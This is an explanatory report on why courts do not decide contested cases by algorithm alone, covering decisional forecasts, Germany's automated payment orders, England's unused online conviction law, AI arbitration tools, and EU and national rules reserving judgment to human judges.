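# Why no court decides cases by algorithm alone, and how forecasts of decisions are used instead

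## What a court decision is and what it means to forecast one

In adjudication, a court settles a dispute or criminal charge by applying law to facts, and its ruling binds the parties. Computers have helped courts register cases and exchange documents for decades. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Administration of Justice* (2026) describes newer applications that already help judges resolve cases, some by assessing facts or anticipating outcomes and others by sorting offenders into risk groups. Much of this is called "predictive justice". In *AI based forecast in judicial proceedings*, a talk to a European Commission webinar in November 2021, Francesco Contini rejected the name: "We do not have predictive justice, we have decisional forecast in judicial proceedings."

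A decisional forecast is an estimate, made before a court rules, of how it will rule. A judge or a party can use it as one input among others. Contini, who studies court technology at the National Research Council of Italy, argued that justice requires more than such an estimate. He pointed to Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which he read as requiring a fair and public hearing and a decision with reasons. He also drew on research into how people experience courts, including whether they had a voice, whether the judge seemed neutral, and whether they understood what happened. A forecast can be correct without providing any of these things.

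This report uses "forecast" rather than "prediction", a distinction also drawn by the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, in its 2018 *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems*. In the charter, to predict is to announce what will happen, as a clairvoyant does, while to forecast is to observe a set of data and envisage a future situation from it. Computer scientists use "prediction" more loosely. Galli and Sartor (2023) explain in *AI Approaches to Predictive Justice* that in machine learning the word covers any inference from known information to unknown, including inferences about the past. A program that reads an old judgment with the verdict removed and works out who won has therefore made a "prediction", but not a forecast.

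The label "predictive justice" causes trouble because it covers so many different things, even if Contini's objection to it is arguably only about wording, since few people who use it believe that a probability amounts to a fair trial. Contissa, in *AI nella Giustizia*, lists police patrol software, risk assessment of suspects and models of court decisions under this heading. At the Court of Appeal of Brescia in Italy, a project called "Predictive Justice" offered statistics on how long similar cases take, and Galli and Sartor found no AI in it. Atzori (2025), in *Prove di giustizia predittiva in Italia*, says that Italian legal writing uses the term far too broadly and that its link with AI was originally accidental.

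### The steps of a decision

To decide a case, software would have to give at least a justification based on an assessment of the relevant facts and applicable rules, according to Contini (2020) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of Humans, Law and Technology Interactions*. *Validity of Law and Decision of Validity*, a chapter by the legal theorist Jerzy Wróblewski, adds an intermediate stage, because a court often has to interpret a legal text before it can use the text as the rule for the case. Including the formal acts at the beginning and end, a decision has about seven steps.

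| Step | What the judge settles | How much the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting the case | Whether the court may hear it at all | Little for a missed deadline; a good deal where the test is how serious a complaint is |
| Finding facts | Which facts matter and whether the evidence proves them | Much: rules of proof do not tell a judge which witness to believe |
| Interpreting the law | Which rule governs and what its words mean | Much where words are vague or sources conflict |
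| Applying the law | Whether the proven facts fall under the rule | Much in borderline cases, little in plain ones |
| Choosing a remedy or sentence | What follows: damages, a prison term, release on conditions | Often a wide range, within statutory limits |
| Giving reasons | How to justify the result to the parties and a higher court | Wording and emphasis; seldom whether to give reasons |
| Signing | Whether to issue the text as the court's ruling | Little, though it is the last chance to change the text |

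The right-hand column measures discretion, meaning a choice that the law leaves open. Discretion is limited because the law still rules out some answers and a higher court may overturn others. Lawyers often use the word only for remedies and sentences, where a statute expressly gives the judge a range. The Council of Europe also applies it to questions such as which facts are relevant, whether the evidence proves them and which source prevails when several conflict. The wider sense is more useful here because a tool can influence the answer to any of those questions even if it plays no part in setting the sentence.

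Even the first step can involve a lot of judgment. The European Court of Human Rights rejected or struck out about 70,000 applications in 2017, and according to the charter it did so largely by applying standards that leave considerable leeway, such as the importance of a complaint. Interpretation is difficult for a different reason, which the charter describes with legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's phrase "open texture of law". Rules come from many sources that do not fit together perfectly, and their meaning stays partly undetermined until someone has to apply them. Coherent arguments can therefore lead to different judgments, depending on which aim of the law a judge puts first.

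In practice, judges move back and forth between the law and the facts rather than working through the steps in order. *Artificial intelligence and real decisions* (Contini, Minissale and Bergman Blix, 2024) draws on fieldwork in Italy in which researchers observed 47 deliberations. One concerned six people whom police had seen taking mimosa flowers from a private garden. The judge, whom the researchers call Ines, at first thought there was nothing to discuss. Then she read the defence brief, which argued that the six had never taken possession of the flowers, and found a ruling of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court of appeal, that treated a similar taking as a mere attempt. A 2018 ruling held instead that a theft is complete once the thief has full control of the goods, even for a short time. With this legal question in mind, Ines went back to the facts. Branches were already in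 the car when the police arrived, so the officers had seen only part of the taking, unlike supermarket guards who watch a shoplifter from the start. She therefore set aside the ruling on attempt and concluded that it was theft.

A written judgment records little of this back-and-forth. The charter describes the legal syllogism (a rule, a fact, a conclusion) as more a way of presenting legal reasoning than a record of it. Contini and colleagues observed this in a trial for sexual violence. The three judges spent their deliberation trying to understand the relationship between the victim and the defendant, then wrote a judgment that cited consistent testimony and corroborating documents. The written reasons still matter because the parties can challenge them on appeal, and writing them down can expose a conclusion the judges cannot justify.

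Contini notes that a draft ruling has no legal effect until it has been signed, stamped, entered in the court's records and served on the parties. Galli and Sartor explain why with the sentence "Giovanni is right", which is an opinion when a friend says it in a bar, a forecast when a lawyer says it to her client, and a decision when the judge with authority over the case says it. The difference lies in the speaker's legal power and the procedure that led up to the words, and software that prints the same sentence has neither. This argument establishes who may decide under present law, but not whether a legislature could give a program that power. Galli and Sartor expect that none will, based on what governments and the public would accept.

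Legal theory sometimes defines the decision process more broadly. *Types of Application of Law and the Decision Making Model* (Leszczyński, 2015) describes a basic model that ends when the court determines the legal consequences of the facts, and a broader one that also includes review and enforcement. In the broader model, a person who becomes involved only on appeal is still part of the process, but joins it after the first order.

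### Four kinds of tool

The oldest kind of software executes fixed rules, which a programmer writes out in advance and the program applies identically every time. Form E, on which divorcing spouses in England and Wales set out their finances, contained a small program of this sort that subtracted a spouse's liabilities from their total assets. Contini recounts how a faulty formula produced wrong net figures in 3,638 proceedings during two periods between 2011 and 2015. The courts settling those divorces relied on the form's totals, though the form itself decided no case. Contini argues more broadly that readers of a law can choose between interpretations, whereas a program supplies a single "pre-packed" one.

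Such tools work well where the rules are detailed and nobody disputes the facts. Galli and Sartor give social security and taxation as examples. The tools work poorly in contested cases, where the parties disagree about facts, law or remedy and someone must choose between them. In the 1980s and 1990s, programmers tried to write legal reasoning as rules. According to the Council of Europe, these "expert systems" became unmanageable at around 200 to 300 rules.

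Forecasts of rulings start from past cases. HYPO, an early program for trade secret disputes, stored precedents, each with its outcome and a list of factors favouring one side or the other, such as whether a competitor could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart. For a new dispute, it looked for precedents with similar factors and used their results to predict the outcome. Most current systems instead learn patterns from large sets of examples, each pairing a description of a case with the judge's decision. Lawyers can buy forecasts from platforms such as Predictice or Case Law Analytics, where they enter the claim, the relevant precedents and the key facts, and receive a likely outcome. Even an accurate forecast only describes what judges tend to do and doesn't show whether they were right to do it.

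A risk score estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a hearing or commit another offence. COMPAS, a commercial program that several American states use, scores defendants on both of those risks and on the risk of violence. Judges may rely on such scores when they decide on release, so people easily confuse the scores with forecasts of rulings. G'sell (2018), in *Automating court decisions*, observes that data scientists see little difference, since either way an algorithm computes a probability from a database. For lawyers the difference is large, because a risk score is about the defendant's future conduct and a forecast of a ruling is about the judge's. A court can treat a risk score as a kind of evidence, open to challenge like any other, but it would be odd for a court to treat a forecast of its own ruling as evidence.

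Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. They have more than one legal use. In 2023 an English appeal judge said he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law he knew well, found the answer acceptable and put it in his judgment. A model can also write a draft judgment, the proposed text of a whole ruling, for a judge to edit, reject or sign.

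The four kinds differ in what they deliver, and one product can combine several. A judge who asks a chatbot how a case should come out gets something like a forecast in prose, but without the database of comparable rulings that a purpose-built system would search.

### From advice to a decision with no human

A tool's influence also depends on how much weight its output carries. Galli and Sartor describe several ways a judge could use the same prediction. The judge might use it to gauge how open a case is, since a lopsided probability suggests there is little to argue about, or to learn how most colleagues would decide. If the prediction comes with an explanation, the judge might also test the reasons given against the case. Galli and Sartor object to requiring judges to follow the prediction or justify departing from it, and to treating the prediction as the decision itself. The possibilities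 therefore range from no tool, through advice and then a default that the judge may reject, to a decision with no human involved.

In an invented bail case, police charge Daniel, a 24-year-old warehouse worker, with burglary. He missed a court date three years ago, and his lawyer has a hospital letter showing that he was in surgery that morning. Under the law of this imaginary country, the judge must release him until trial unless there is a substantial risk that he will not return to court, and she may attach conditions to his release.

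Without a tool, the judge reads the file and hears both sides. The prosecutor brings up the missed date, the defence produces the letter, and the judge believes it. She then decides what "substantial" means for a man with a job, a fixed address and one unavoidable absence, and releases him on condition that he report to a police station every week. She has made every choice herself, and her reasons mention the letter.

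In a version of the case with advice, a court officer hands the judge a risk score of 4 out of 6 for failure to appear. The program has counted the missed date, but it has no field for surgery. The law is unchanged, and the judge considers the score at the fact-finding step, where she may give it whatever weight she likes. But she has one more item to assess, and the defence has to explain why the score overstates the risk. She can still release Daniel on the same terms, though Contini, writing about a judge in this position, doubts how easily she would go against a high score.

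Court rules could go further by making detention the default. Suppose they turn any score of 4 or more into a recommendation to detain, and the software fills in the detention order. The judge has the same formal power as before, since she may strike out the order and write her own. But release now takes more effort than detention. To release Daniel, she must open the file, find the letter and compose reasons, while to detain him she only has to sign. Somebody has also already answered questions of law for the software to apply, by deciding that 4 out of 6 counts as "substantial" and that weekly reporting would not be enough. G'sell foresaw something close to this for routine litigation, with courts issuing predrafted decisions that a judge need only sign, and called the step from an algorithm's recommendation to its decision "nearly imperceptible".

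At the far end of the scale, the order takes effect as soon as the program computes the score. This is a solely automated decision, one that takes legal effect without any person having considered the individual case. If the judge in the previous version signs a stack of detention orders without opening the files, those decisions are also solely automated, because nobody has considered the cases. Whoever set the threshold at 4 did exercise discretion, but only once, for every defendant, and without knowing anything about Daniel. If Daniel can appeal, a judge may still read the hospital letter, but he will already have spent some days in jail.

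## Courts that come closest to deciding without a human

Since the 1980s, German courts have issued millions of debt-collection orders that take effect without anyone having considered the case. Estonia has never had a machine as a judge, though it is the country people usually name as having appointed one.

### Estonia's "robot judge"

In March 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that the Estonian Ministry of Justice had asked the government's chief data officer to design a "robot judge" for small claims under €7,000. Both sides would upload their documents, the program would rule, and the loser could appeal to a human judge. Such a system would have decided contested cases, since the parties to a small claim often disagree about whether one owes the other anything.

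In February 2022 the ministry published a denial, *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*, which called the article misleading and said that the Estonian public sector had never had such a project "or even an ambition". The story still circulated afterwards. In *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements* (2023), the Estonian judge Kai Härmand writes that a Google search for "robot judge" in January 2023 reported 58.9 million results.

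The Estonian Ministry of Justice did plan to automate the order for payment. This is an order to pay a claimed debt, which a court issues without a hearing and the debtor can object to. A single department of one Estonian courthouse handles all of these orders, which make up about half of the country's civil cases. In 2022 court officials still ran the procedure. Their software tracked deadlines, generated the documents and sent them out without a signature, while the officials did some checks by hand, for instance on debtors' addresses. The ministry thought that a procedure with so few steps "could be autonomous or automatized in the future". It had two more modest machine learning projects at the time, one that transcribed hearings and another that removed names from published decisions.

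A year later Härmand still described the procedure as "semi-automatic", as it had been since 2006. A separate bill on automated decisions by public authorities, not courts, had stalled in parliament. Härmand refers to "small-claims processes" but cites the provisions on orders for payment. If an Estonian judge can use the two terms interchangeably, a foreign magazine could easily have mistaken a plan for undisputed debts for a plan for a robot judge. The difference matters because a debtor who objects to an order for payment takes the claim out of the simplified procedure.

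### Germany's automated order for payment

Germany has had for decades the kind of procedure Estonia was planning. The *Mahnverfahren* is meant for creditors who expect no dispute and want an enforceable order without a lawsuit. Section 689 of the German code of civil procedure expressly permits machine processing. Stuttgart's local court began processing these cases by machine on 1 October 1982, and the other German states followed in stages. Stuttgart has since handled about 30 million cases and issued more than 20 million enforcement orders, according to *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024) by the state's statistical office, the Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg. On average, 42 days pass between the application and the enforcement order.

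Suppose a bicycle shop in Stuttgart has sold Ms Weber a bicycle for €900, and she refuses to pay because the frame cracked in the first week. The shop's owner applies for a payment order through a website run jointly by the German states. The owner enters the names and addresses, the sum, the interest and the invoice date, and picks the type of claim from a numbered catalogue, where a contract of sale is number 11. The owner must also declare that the shop has already delivered what it owed in return, or that it owed nothing. The shop did hand over a bicycle, so the owner makes the declaration. The application has no field for whether the customer has complained.

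The owner can't send the court evidence at this stage either, and neither can anyone else. In *Die maschinelle Bearbeitung der gerichtlichen Mahnverfahren* (2021), the German states' justice ministries warn applicants not to enclose receipts or reminders, because the court would have to return them unexamined. Paper forms go to data entry or a scanner without anyone looking them over first.

The court's software then checks whether the application is complete and admissible. It also checks for errors that can be detected from the application alone, such as a postcode that does not match the town, a trial court without jurisdiction over that kind of claim, or an interest rate above the legal maximum on a consumer loan. If it finds a fault, the court writes to the applicant, and the case does not proceed until the applicant has answered in full.

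The bicycle shop's application has no such faults, so the order goes out, probably on the day the application arrives or the next working day. It carries the court's seal and a printed note that the machine-made copy is valid without a signature. Under section 692 of the code, the order must also include a notice to Ms Weber that the court has not examined whether the shop is entitled to the money.

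The order comes with an objection form, which Ms Weber has two weeks to use. If she objects, either side can have the case sent to an ordinary court, where a judge will hear about the cracked frame, though the shop must first pay the additional court fees. If she does nothing, the shop can apply for an enforcement order, which allows a bailiff to seize her property. Under section 700 of the code, this order has the same force as a default judgment, the ruling a court makes against a party who has not responded. Ms Weber then has another two weeks to object and get her case before a judge, but the bailiff may proceed in the meantime unless a court orders a halt. If she misses this deadline too, she owes the €900 plus costs, even though nobody at the court has heard about the crack.

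In a routine case like this one, the steps of a court decision look very different from those in a trial.

| Step | Who or what takes it when the debtor stays silent |
|---|---|
| Admitting the case | The software, by checking the application |
| Finding facts | Nobody; the court goes by the creditor's statement |
| Interpreting the law | The people who designed the form and the checks, once for all cases |
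| Applying the law | The software, only where the application alone is enough |
| Choosing a remedy | The creditor names the sum; the software adds costs and works out interest |
| Giving reasons | Nobody |
| Signing | Nobody; the printed seal is enough |

A judge giving even a default judgment in an ordinary German lawsuit must decide whether the facts the claimant alleges would entitle the claimant to the money. The judge accepts those facts because the other side has not disputed them. The automated procedure examines neither the facts nor that legal question, apart from the few legal points that the software can check.

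People at the court get involved in some cases. The software compares each sum with preset thresholds, and when an amount is far above the average, the court may not award it without looking further. The court can also take a case out of machine processing to check the procedure or for technical reasons. Staff then open a conventional file, add an "N" to the case number, and send out forms with a black corner so that colleagues can recognize them when they come back. Cases in which the order has to go to a debtor abroad, or to a member of the NATO forces stationed in Germany, never enter the automated system. A *Rechtspfleger*, a trained court officer who is not a judge, usually handles such files.

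But these triggers have little to do with whether the debt exists. The thresholds catch unusually large claims, so an invented debt of €900 passes as easily as a real one. Clerks who type in applications by hand see the claims, but have no reason to ask whether they are true. The Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg assumes that staff typed in about 1,500 of the roughly 337,000 applications that reached the court in Baden-Württemberg in 2023, spending about seven minutes on each.

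The enforcement order is therefore a solely automated decision made by a court. The argument for the procedure is that nobody has disputed the claim, and that a debtor who wants a judge can get one by returning a form. This argument is good when the debtor read the order and knew the money was due, but weaker when the debtor was away, ill or unable to understand the letter. Stuttgart has issued roughly two enforcement orders for every three cases, but one cannot tell from that figure how many of the debtors who did not respond owed the money.

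Poland's electronic payment orders show the risk of treating a defendant's silence as agreement. Since 2009, a court in Lublin has issued payment orders in simple cases through an online system. Marcin Gorski, a lawyer and professor at the University of Łódź who has given free legal aid for many years, told AlgorithmWatch for *All Rise For the Honorable AI* that fraudsters soon learned to exploit the system. They used unlawfully obtained personal data to claim money from people, many of them elderly and living on small pensions. The defendants did not have to receive the papers in person, and most sought help only after several months of enforcement. The software did not detect even that one company was making many similar claims. Gorski did not say how many victims there were. German courts deliver their orders by formal service, which makes this kind of fraud harder, although formal service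 can still mean leaving an envelope in a letterbox.

A human clerk could have missed the same fraud. But the legal scholar Martin Fries argues in *Automatische Rechtspflege* that a system following a fixed protocol produces its effects, good or bad, far more consistently than manual processing, and takes longer to stop. A person processing claims by hand might at least get suspicious at the twentieth identical one.

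### Automatic online conviction in England and Wales

England and Wales have legislated for something similar in criminal law. Under section 3 of the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022*, a person accused of certain minor offences can plead guilty online and agree to the conviction and the penalty. Under the Act, the accused "is convicted of the offence by virtue of accepting" this option. No magistrate considers the case, although the law treats the conviction as one by a magistrates' court.

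Only adults and companies can use the option, and only for offences that magistrates try and that carry no prison sentence. Ministers must list the eligible offences in regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The Ministry of Justice first chose three offences: travelling by train without a ticket, travelling by tram without a ticket, and fishing with a rod without a licence. The ministry's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980* (2024) describes these offences as straightforward and common, with enough data on past sentences to set a standard penalty with confidence. The ministry planned a review within two years, with a view to adding more offences.

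The government's equalities statement, *Automatic Online Convictions and Penalties (AOCP)*, lists the proposed penalties.

| Offence | Fine | Victim surcharge (40% of the fine) | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail fare evasion | £66 | £26.40 | Up to £10 |
| Tram fare evasion | £80 | £32.00 | Up to £10 |
| Fishing without a licence | £123 | £49.20 | Up to £10 |

The offender would also pay the prosecution's costs. The prosecutor sets those costs and the compensation, up to the maximum in the regulations. The process hardly involves an algorithm. The defendant's plea settles guilt, ministers and Parliament have fixed the fine in advance, and the software records the plea and looks up the amount.

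The online system charges every defendant the same fine, whereas a magistrate takes income into account. It therefore does not simply reproduce what courts do more efficiently, as the Ministry of Justice wrote that it was meant to. In the equalities statement, the ministry accepted that poorer defendants might pay more than they would in court and richer ones less. It said the website would explain this, so people on low incomes "should be motivated to opt out". This relies on poorer defendants reading the explanation, understanding it and choosing the slower route.

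Guilty pleas raise a similar problem. A plea is supposed to mean that nothing is in dispute, but people plead guilty for other reasons. The Legal Education Foundation describes a businessman who pleaded guilty to evading a bus fare because it seemed simplest, even though he had a complete defence. He appealed only after a court ordered him to pay £755 on top of the fare. The Foundation also cites research suggesting that defendants without a lawyer did not understand the difference between a defence, which means they are not guilty, and mitigation, which is only a reason for a lighter penalty. The government promised to show defendants the evidence against them and take them through a "decision tree" of questions before they pleaded. These questions might well have stopped the businessman from pleading guilty if one of them had covered his defence.

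Defendants who regretted their plea would have been able to withdraw during a short cooling-off period, or later ask a magistrates' court to set the conviction aside as unjust. A single magistrate can grant such a request, but only a larger bench can refuse it, after both sides have had the chance to attend and argue. The court can also replace a penalty if it finds the amount unjust. On paper, these safeguards are more generous than those for a German debtor, who has to act within a deadline.

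None of this has been tried in practice. The idea goes back at least to a 2016 consultation, in which a fifth of respondents opposed it, some because no judge would be involved. The ministry dropped an earlier bill with the same plan in April 2017 (The Register, *Ministry of Justice scraps 'conviction by computer' law*, 2017). Section 3 of the 2022 Act came into force on 7 November 2023, and the government laid draft regulations listing the three offences before Parliament on 4 December. It withdrew them on 23 January 2024. Parliament's record of the draft regulations has the entry "Instrument cannot become law" for that day and gives no reason.

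England has a law on automatic online conviction, but as of May 2026 nobody could have been lawfully convicted under it. Section 16H of the *Magistrates' Courts Act 1980* allows such a conviction only for an offence named in regulations, and ministers had not yet made the list of eligible offences, according to the barrister Alex McHugh in *Single Justice Procedure and Automatic Online Conviction and Penalty*, a practice note updated that month. McHugh also writes that defendants have been able to choose the procedure since November 2023, which gives the impression that it is in use, but they cannot choose it until regulations name an offence.

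Minor cases go instead to a single magistrate, who decides them on paper and behind closed doors. This "single justice procedure" accounted for 780,383 prosecutions in 2024 (*Single Justice Procedure labelled secretive and unfair*, New Law Journal, 2025). A human decides each case, but the charity Transform Justice has called for radical reform of this procedure too.

### Release without a judge in Kentucky

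In the US state of Kentucky, some defendants leave jail before trial without a judge reviewing their case. The state's Supreme Court has authorised court employees called pretrial officers to release people who face minor, non-violent charges and have low enough risk scores. The officer calculates the score, checks it and the charge against the court's criteria, and arranges the release.

The judges who wrote the criteria have in effect decided these cases in advance, as whoever set the threshold did in the imaginary bail case. But here the default is reversed. A low score can get a defendant released without a judge, but defendants who do not qualify go before a judge in the usual way, so a high score alone cannot keep anyone in jail. A mistake in the defendant's favour may still harm someone else, such as a victim, and a prosecutor who objects has to ask a judge to change the terms afterwards.

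This is a weaker counterexample than the German one. An officer handles each case, though the officer has little to decide, and neither side has yet argued for or against release. The decision is also provisional and does not determine guilt.

### Private arbitration

If a machine ever decides a real dispute on its own, it may well do so in arbitration, where two sides agree, often in a contract signed long before any dispute arises, to let a private person settle their disputes. The arbitrator's power comes from that agreement, so an arbitrator, unlike a court, cannot summon a defendant who never agreed to arbitrate. An arbitrator also cannot send a bailiff, so if the loser refuses to pay, the winner must ask a court to enforce the award.

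Another reason Fries gives for not counting arbitrators among the institutions that administer justice is that they are largely free to decide how closely to follow the law, whereas judges are bound by it. The parties can choose to have their dispute decided by rough commercial fairness. In return, the loser usually gives up the right to a full appeal. An arbitrator's mistake can therefore be harder to undo than a judge's, because a court will set an award aside only on limited grounds, for example if one side had no chance to present its case.

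The best-known attempt to automate arbitration is Ultima Ratio, an online arbitration court founded by members of the Polish Notary Association. When Polish media reported on it in 2019, the founders believed they could automate 80% of case management and of the issuing of verdicts, and promised to have the system running within a year. Five years later the system had still not begun to operate, and co-founder Robert Szczepanek admitted to AlgorithmWatch that it "didn't provide the promised results". He has since turned to language models, in a partnership with Microsoft, and hopes to cut the time needed to prepare a decision by 90%. Arbitrators, who are paid by the hour, would still work on each case but spend fewer hours on it.

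Another Polish company, ENOIK, did open an arbitration court of this kind in early 2024. Once the evidence is in, its software suggests an outcome based on more than half a million cases from the ordinary courts. A human arbitrator then assesses both the facts and the software's analysis before ruling. ENOIK promises to resolve disputes within 40 working hours. Anna Cybulko, a specialist in equality law, told AlgorithmWatch that people who have to work two or four times as fast as normal, on the basis of a system's results, cannot be held accountable for their work. Her objection is serious, but the promised time alone does not show how carefully ENOIK's arbitrators read their files.

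The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of arbitration, launched an "AI arbitrator" in November 2025, starting with construction disputes that the parties argue on documents, without witnesses. The tool analyses the claims and drafts an award, which is not binding until a human arbitrator has reviewed it and issued the final version. It comes closer to judging than the German software does, because it handles contested cases.

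Two companies could presumably agree to drop the arbitrator and accept the software's output. A court might not enforce it, since many arbitration laws assume that an arbitrator is a person. The companies would have chosen to let software decide their dispute, an option that defendants in public courts don't have.

### The claim that survives

It is not true that a human judge makes every court decision, and the German enforcement order is enough to refute it. A narrower claim does hold: **no court is known to operate a procedure in which software alone gives a binding ruling on a contested case.**

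A case counts as contested here only if a party has told the court that they disagree. Ms Weber has a good defence, but the claim that no court decides contested cases by algorithm alone doesn't cover her case unless she sends back the form. It also doesn't cover an English defendant who pleaded guilty online by mistake. The claim is only about what a court's procedure allows, so it is consistent with the software that courts in Abu Dhabi, Kazakhstan and China have for drafting rulings for a judge to sign. However, a signature does not prove that the judge has read the draft.

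## Laws that reserve the judgment to a human judge

The EU's main rule on automated decisions stops software from deciding alone but lets a parliament make exceptions, so it probably permits Germany's enforcement orders. Other laws restrict how human judges use software. France bars judges from basing certain rulings on a computer profile of a person, and the Indian state of Kerala bars its trial judges from using AI at all to reach their findings. A judge who considers a risk score and then follows it can therefore comply with EU data protection law and still break French law.

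### EU data protection law

Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation binds companies and public bodies, including courts, as Recital 20 in its preamble confirms. It protects only human beings, so a company that lost a lawsuit decided by a computer program could not invoke Article 22.

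The article makes exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when the person has explicitly consented, or when EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for courts. German law expressly permits machine processing of payment orders, and Ms Weber could have brought the case before a judge by returning a form, so her enforcement order probably falls within this exception.

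Under Article 22, a parliament could use the same exception to let software rule on contested small claims. The harder obstacle would be the right to a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, under the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter. Neither text explicitly requires a human tribunal, presumably because their drafters didn't imagine any other kind.

Enforcement is also weaker against courts than against companies. To protect judicial independence, Recital 20 exempts courts acting in their judicial capacity from supervision by the ordinary data protection authorities, and suggests that a body within the judiciary could supervise them instead. A litigant who thinks a court has broken Article 22 will usually have to raise this on appeal.

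The European Commission has proposed restructuring Article 22 as part of a wider simplification of digital law. A draft compromise text that circulated among the member states' governments in March 2026 appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

Criminal cases come under a separate law, Directive (EU) 2016/680, known as the Law Enforcement Directive. Governments must write a directive's requirements into national law. This one covers public authorities that investigate or prosecute crimes or carry out sentences, and its preamble extends it to criminal courts. Under Article 11, governments must prohibit solely automated decisions that have "an adverse legal effect" on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. Unlike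 the GDPR, the directive has no exception for consent, which makes sense because a suspect in custody cannot easily refuse.

Article 11 would help protect Daniel, the warehouse worker in the invented bail case, if a program's score put him in jail without a judge. But a law could authorise the automatic order and give him a right to human intervention afterwards, so he would wait for it in jail. Article 5 of the European Convention gives him more protection, because it requires the authorities to bring an arrested person promptly before a judge or a similar officer. The directive also requires extra safeguards for automated decisions based on health data, so a program with a field for surgery would face stricter rules than one that ignored Daniel's hospital letter.

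In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice considered automated analysis of phone and internet data. Because such systems make errors, it required "individual re-examination by non-automated means" before the authorities take any measure against a particular person. Leonardo Parona discusses the ruling in *Case 1* (2026), which compares how different legal systems would treat an automated refusal of a bonus. Human review only after an objection, as in Germany, would not meet the court's standard. However, the surveillance was far more intrusive than a debt claim, and it is unclear how far the court's reasoning extends.

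### The EU's AI Act

Before the EU legislated on AI, the main European text on AI in courts was the Council of Europe's 2018 charter, which is not binding. Its five principles cover fundamental rights, discrimination, the quality and security of data, transparency, and "user control". Under the user control principle, a judge should always be able to review the data behind a tool's result and should not have to follow that result. Litigants should learn whether the result is binding, and should keep their right to a court.

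The AI Act of 2024 turned some of this into law. Its Annex III lists the uses of AI that count as high-risk. One entry covers systems meant to "assist a judicial authority" with research, with interpreting facts and law, and with applying the law to a particular case. The Act binds the companies that supply such tools and the courts that use them. The entry also covers arbitration and mediation tools where the outcome has legal effects for the parties. A lawyer who buys a decisional forecast to advise a client is not a judicial authority, so the entry doesn't cover the lawyer's tool.

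The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of AI systems that are high-risk and of systems that are not. The examples appear to come from draft guidelines that the Commission opened for consultation on 19 May 2026, as Joe Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

| Task | High-risk? |
|---|---|
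| Drafting a judgment, or part of its reasoning | Yes |
| Drafting orders for payment or small-claims decisions | Yes |
| Reading the facts of a case, then picking precedents and suggesting how they apply | Yes |
| Searching a case law database by keyword | No |
| Sorting new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | No |
| Recommending whether a claim is admissible, beyond technical checks | Yes |
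| Transcribing hearings | No |
| Checking a judge's finished draft for factual questions it has missed | No, if the tool doesn't suggest the answers |

Several of the exemptions rest on Article 6(3), which takes a listed system out of the high-risk category if, for example, it does only a narrow procedural task or improves work a person has already finished. The Commission looks at how close the tool comes to the decision. The Commission would not exempt software that recommends rejecting a claim as inadmissible, even if court staff review every recommendation, because the software has already assessed the substance.

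Despite the example of orders for payment, the AI Act may not apply to Germany's system, the court system that comes closest to deciding without a human. The Act covers only AI, and its preamble excludes software that merely executes rules written by people. A program that checks postcodes and interest rates against a list is probably that kind of software.

The Act allows high-risk systems, and its list of prohibited practices does not include deciding lawsuits. A court may use a high-risk tool to draft a judgment, and a judge may sign the draft without changing a word. The Act sets no minimum time for reading the file. The supplier must manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The court must assign that oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These people must be able to override the output, and the supplier must enable them to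 stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

The Act's clearest statement about judging is in its preamble. Recital 61 says that AI may support judges but should not replace them: "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity." Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not themselves create obligations. A government that wanted an automated court would find it awkward to justify contradicting the recital, but doing so would not by itself breach any article of the Act.

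None of the duties for high-risk court tools apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few weeks earlier the EU adopted an amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to the preamble, the delay was mainly due to missing technical standards and unprepared national authorities. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the standards for high-risk systems and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's research service in *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

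Courts that already have a tool have even longer to comply. A system in use before December 2027 is generally exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court could therefore install a drafting tool in 2027 and use it for almost three years before the tool had to meet the Act's requirements.

### National rules that go further

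France has had a rule on computers in court since 1978. In its current form, Article 47 of the French data protection act applies to rulings that involve assessing a person's conduct. It forbids courts to base these rulings on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality, even if a judge also considers the rest of the file. The article doesn't cover programs that search case law or calculate interest, and it doesn't specify how much a court must rely on a profile before it counts as a basis for the ruling. A different French law bars people from profiling judges.

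French administrative offices have more freedom. Maximilien Lanna explains in *Case 1* that they may base an individual decision entirely on an algorithm under certain conditions. The office must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain how the algorithm worked in that person's case. A decision without the required notice is void. Lanna concludes that if an office cannot explain a machine-learning system, it may use the system only to support a human decision.

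When Italian courts use AI, Article 15 of Law 132 of 2025 reserves to the magistrate (a term that in Italy includes prosecutors) every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing orders. This covers most of the steps of a court decision, including some that a tool could influence long before anyone signs. The law doesn't forbid magistrates to consult AI on any of these questions, so long as they make the decisions themselves. But it makes no exception for undisputed claims, so Italy would have to amend the article to let an AI system issue payment orders.

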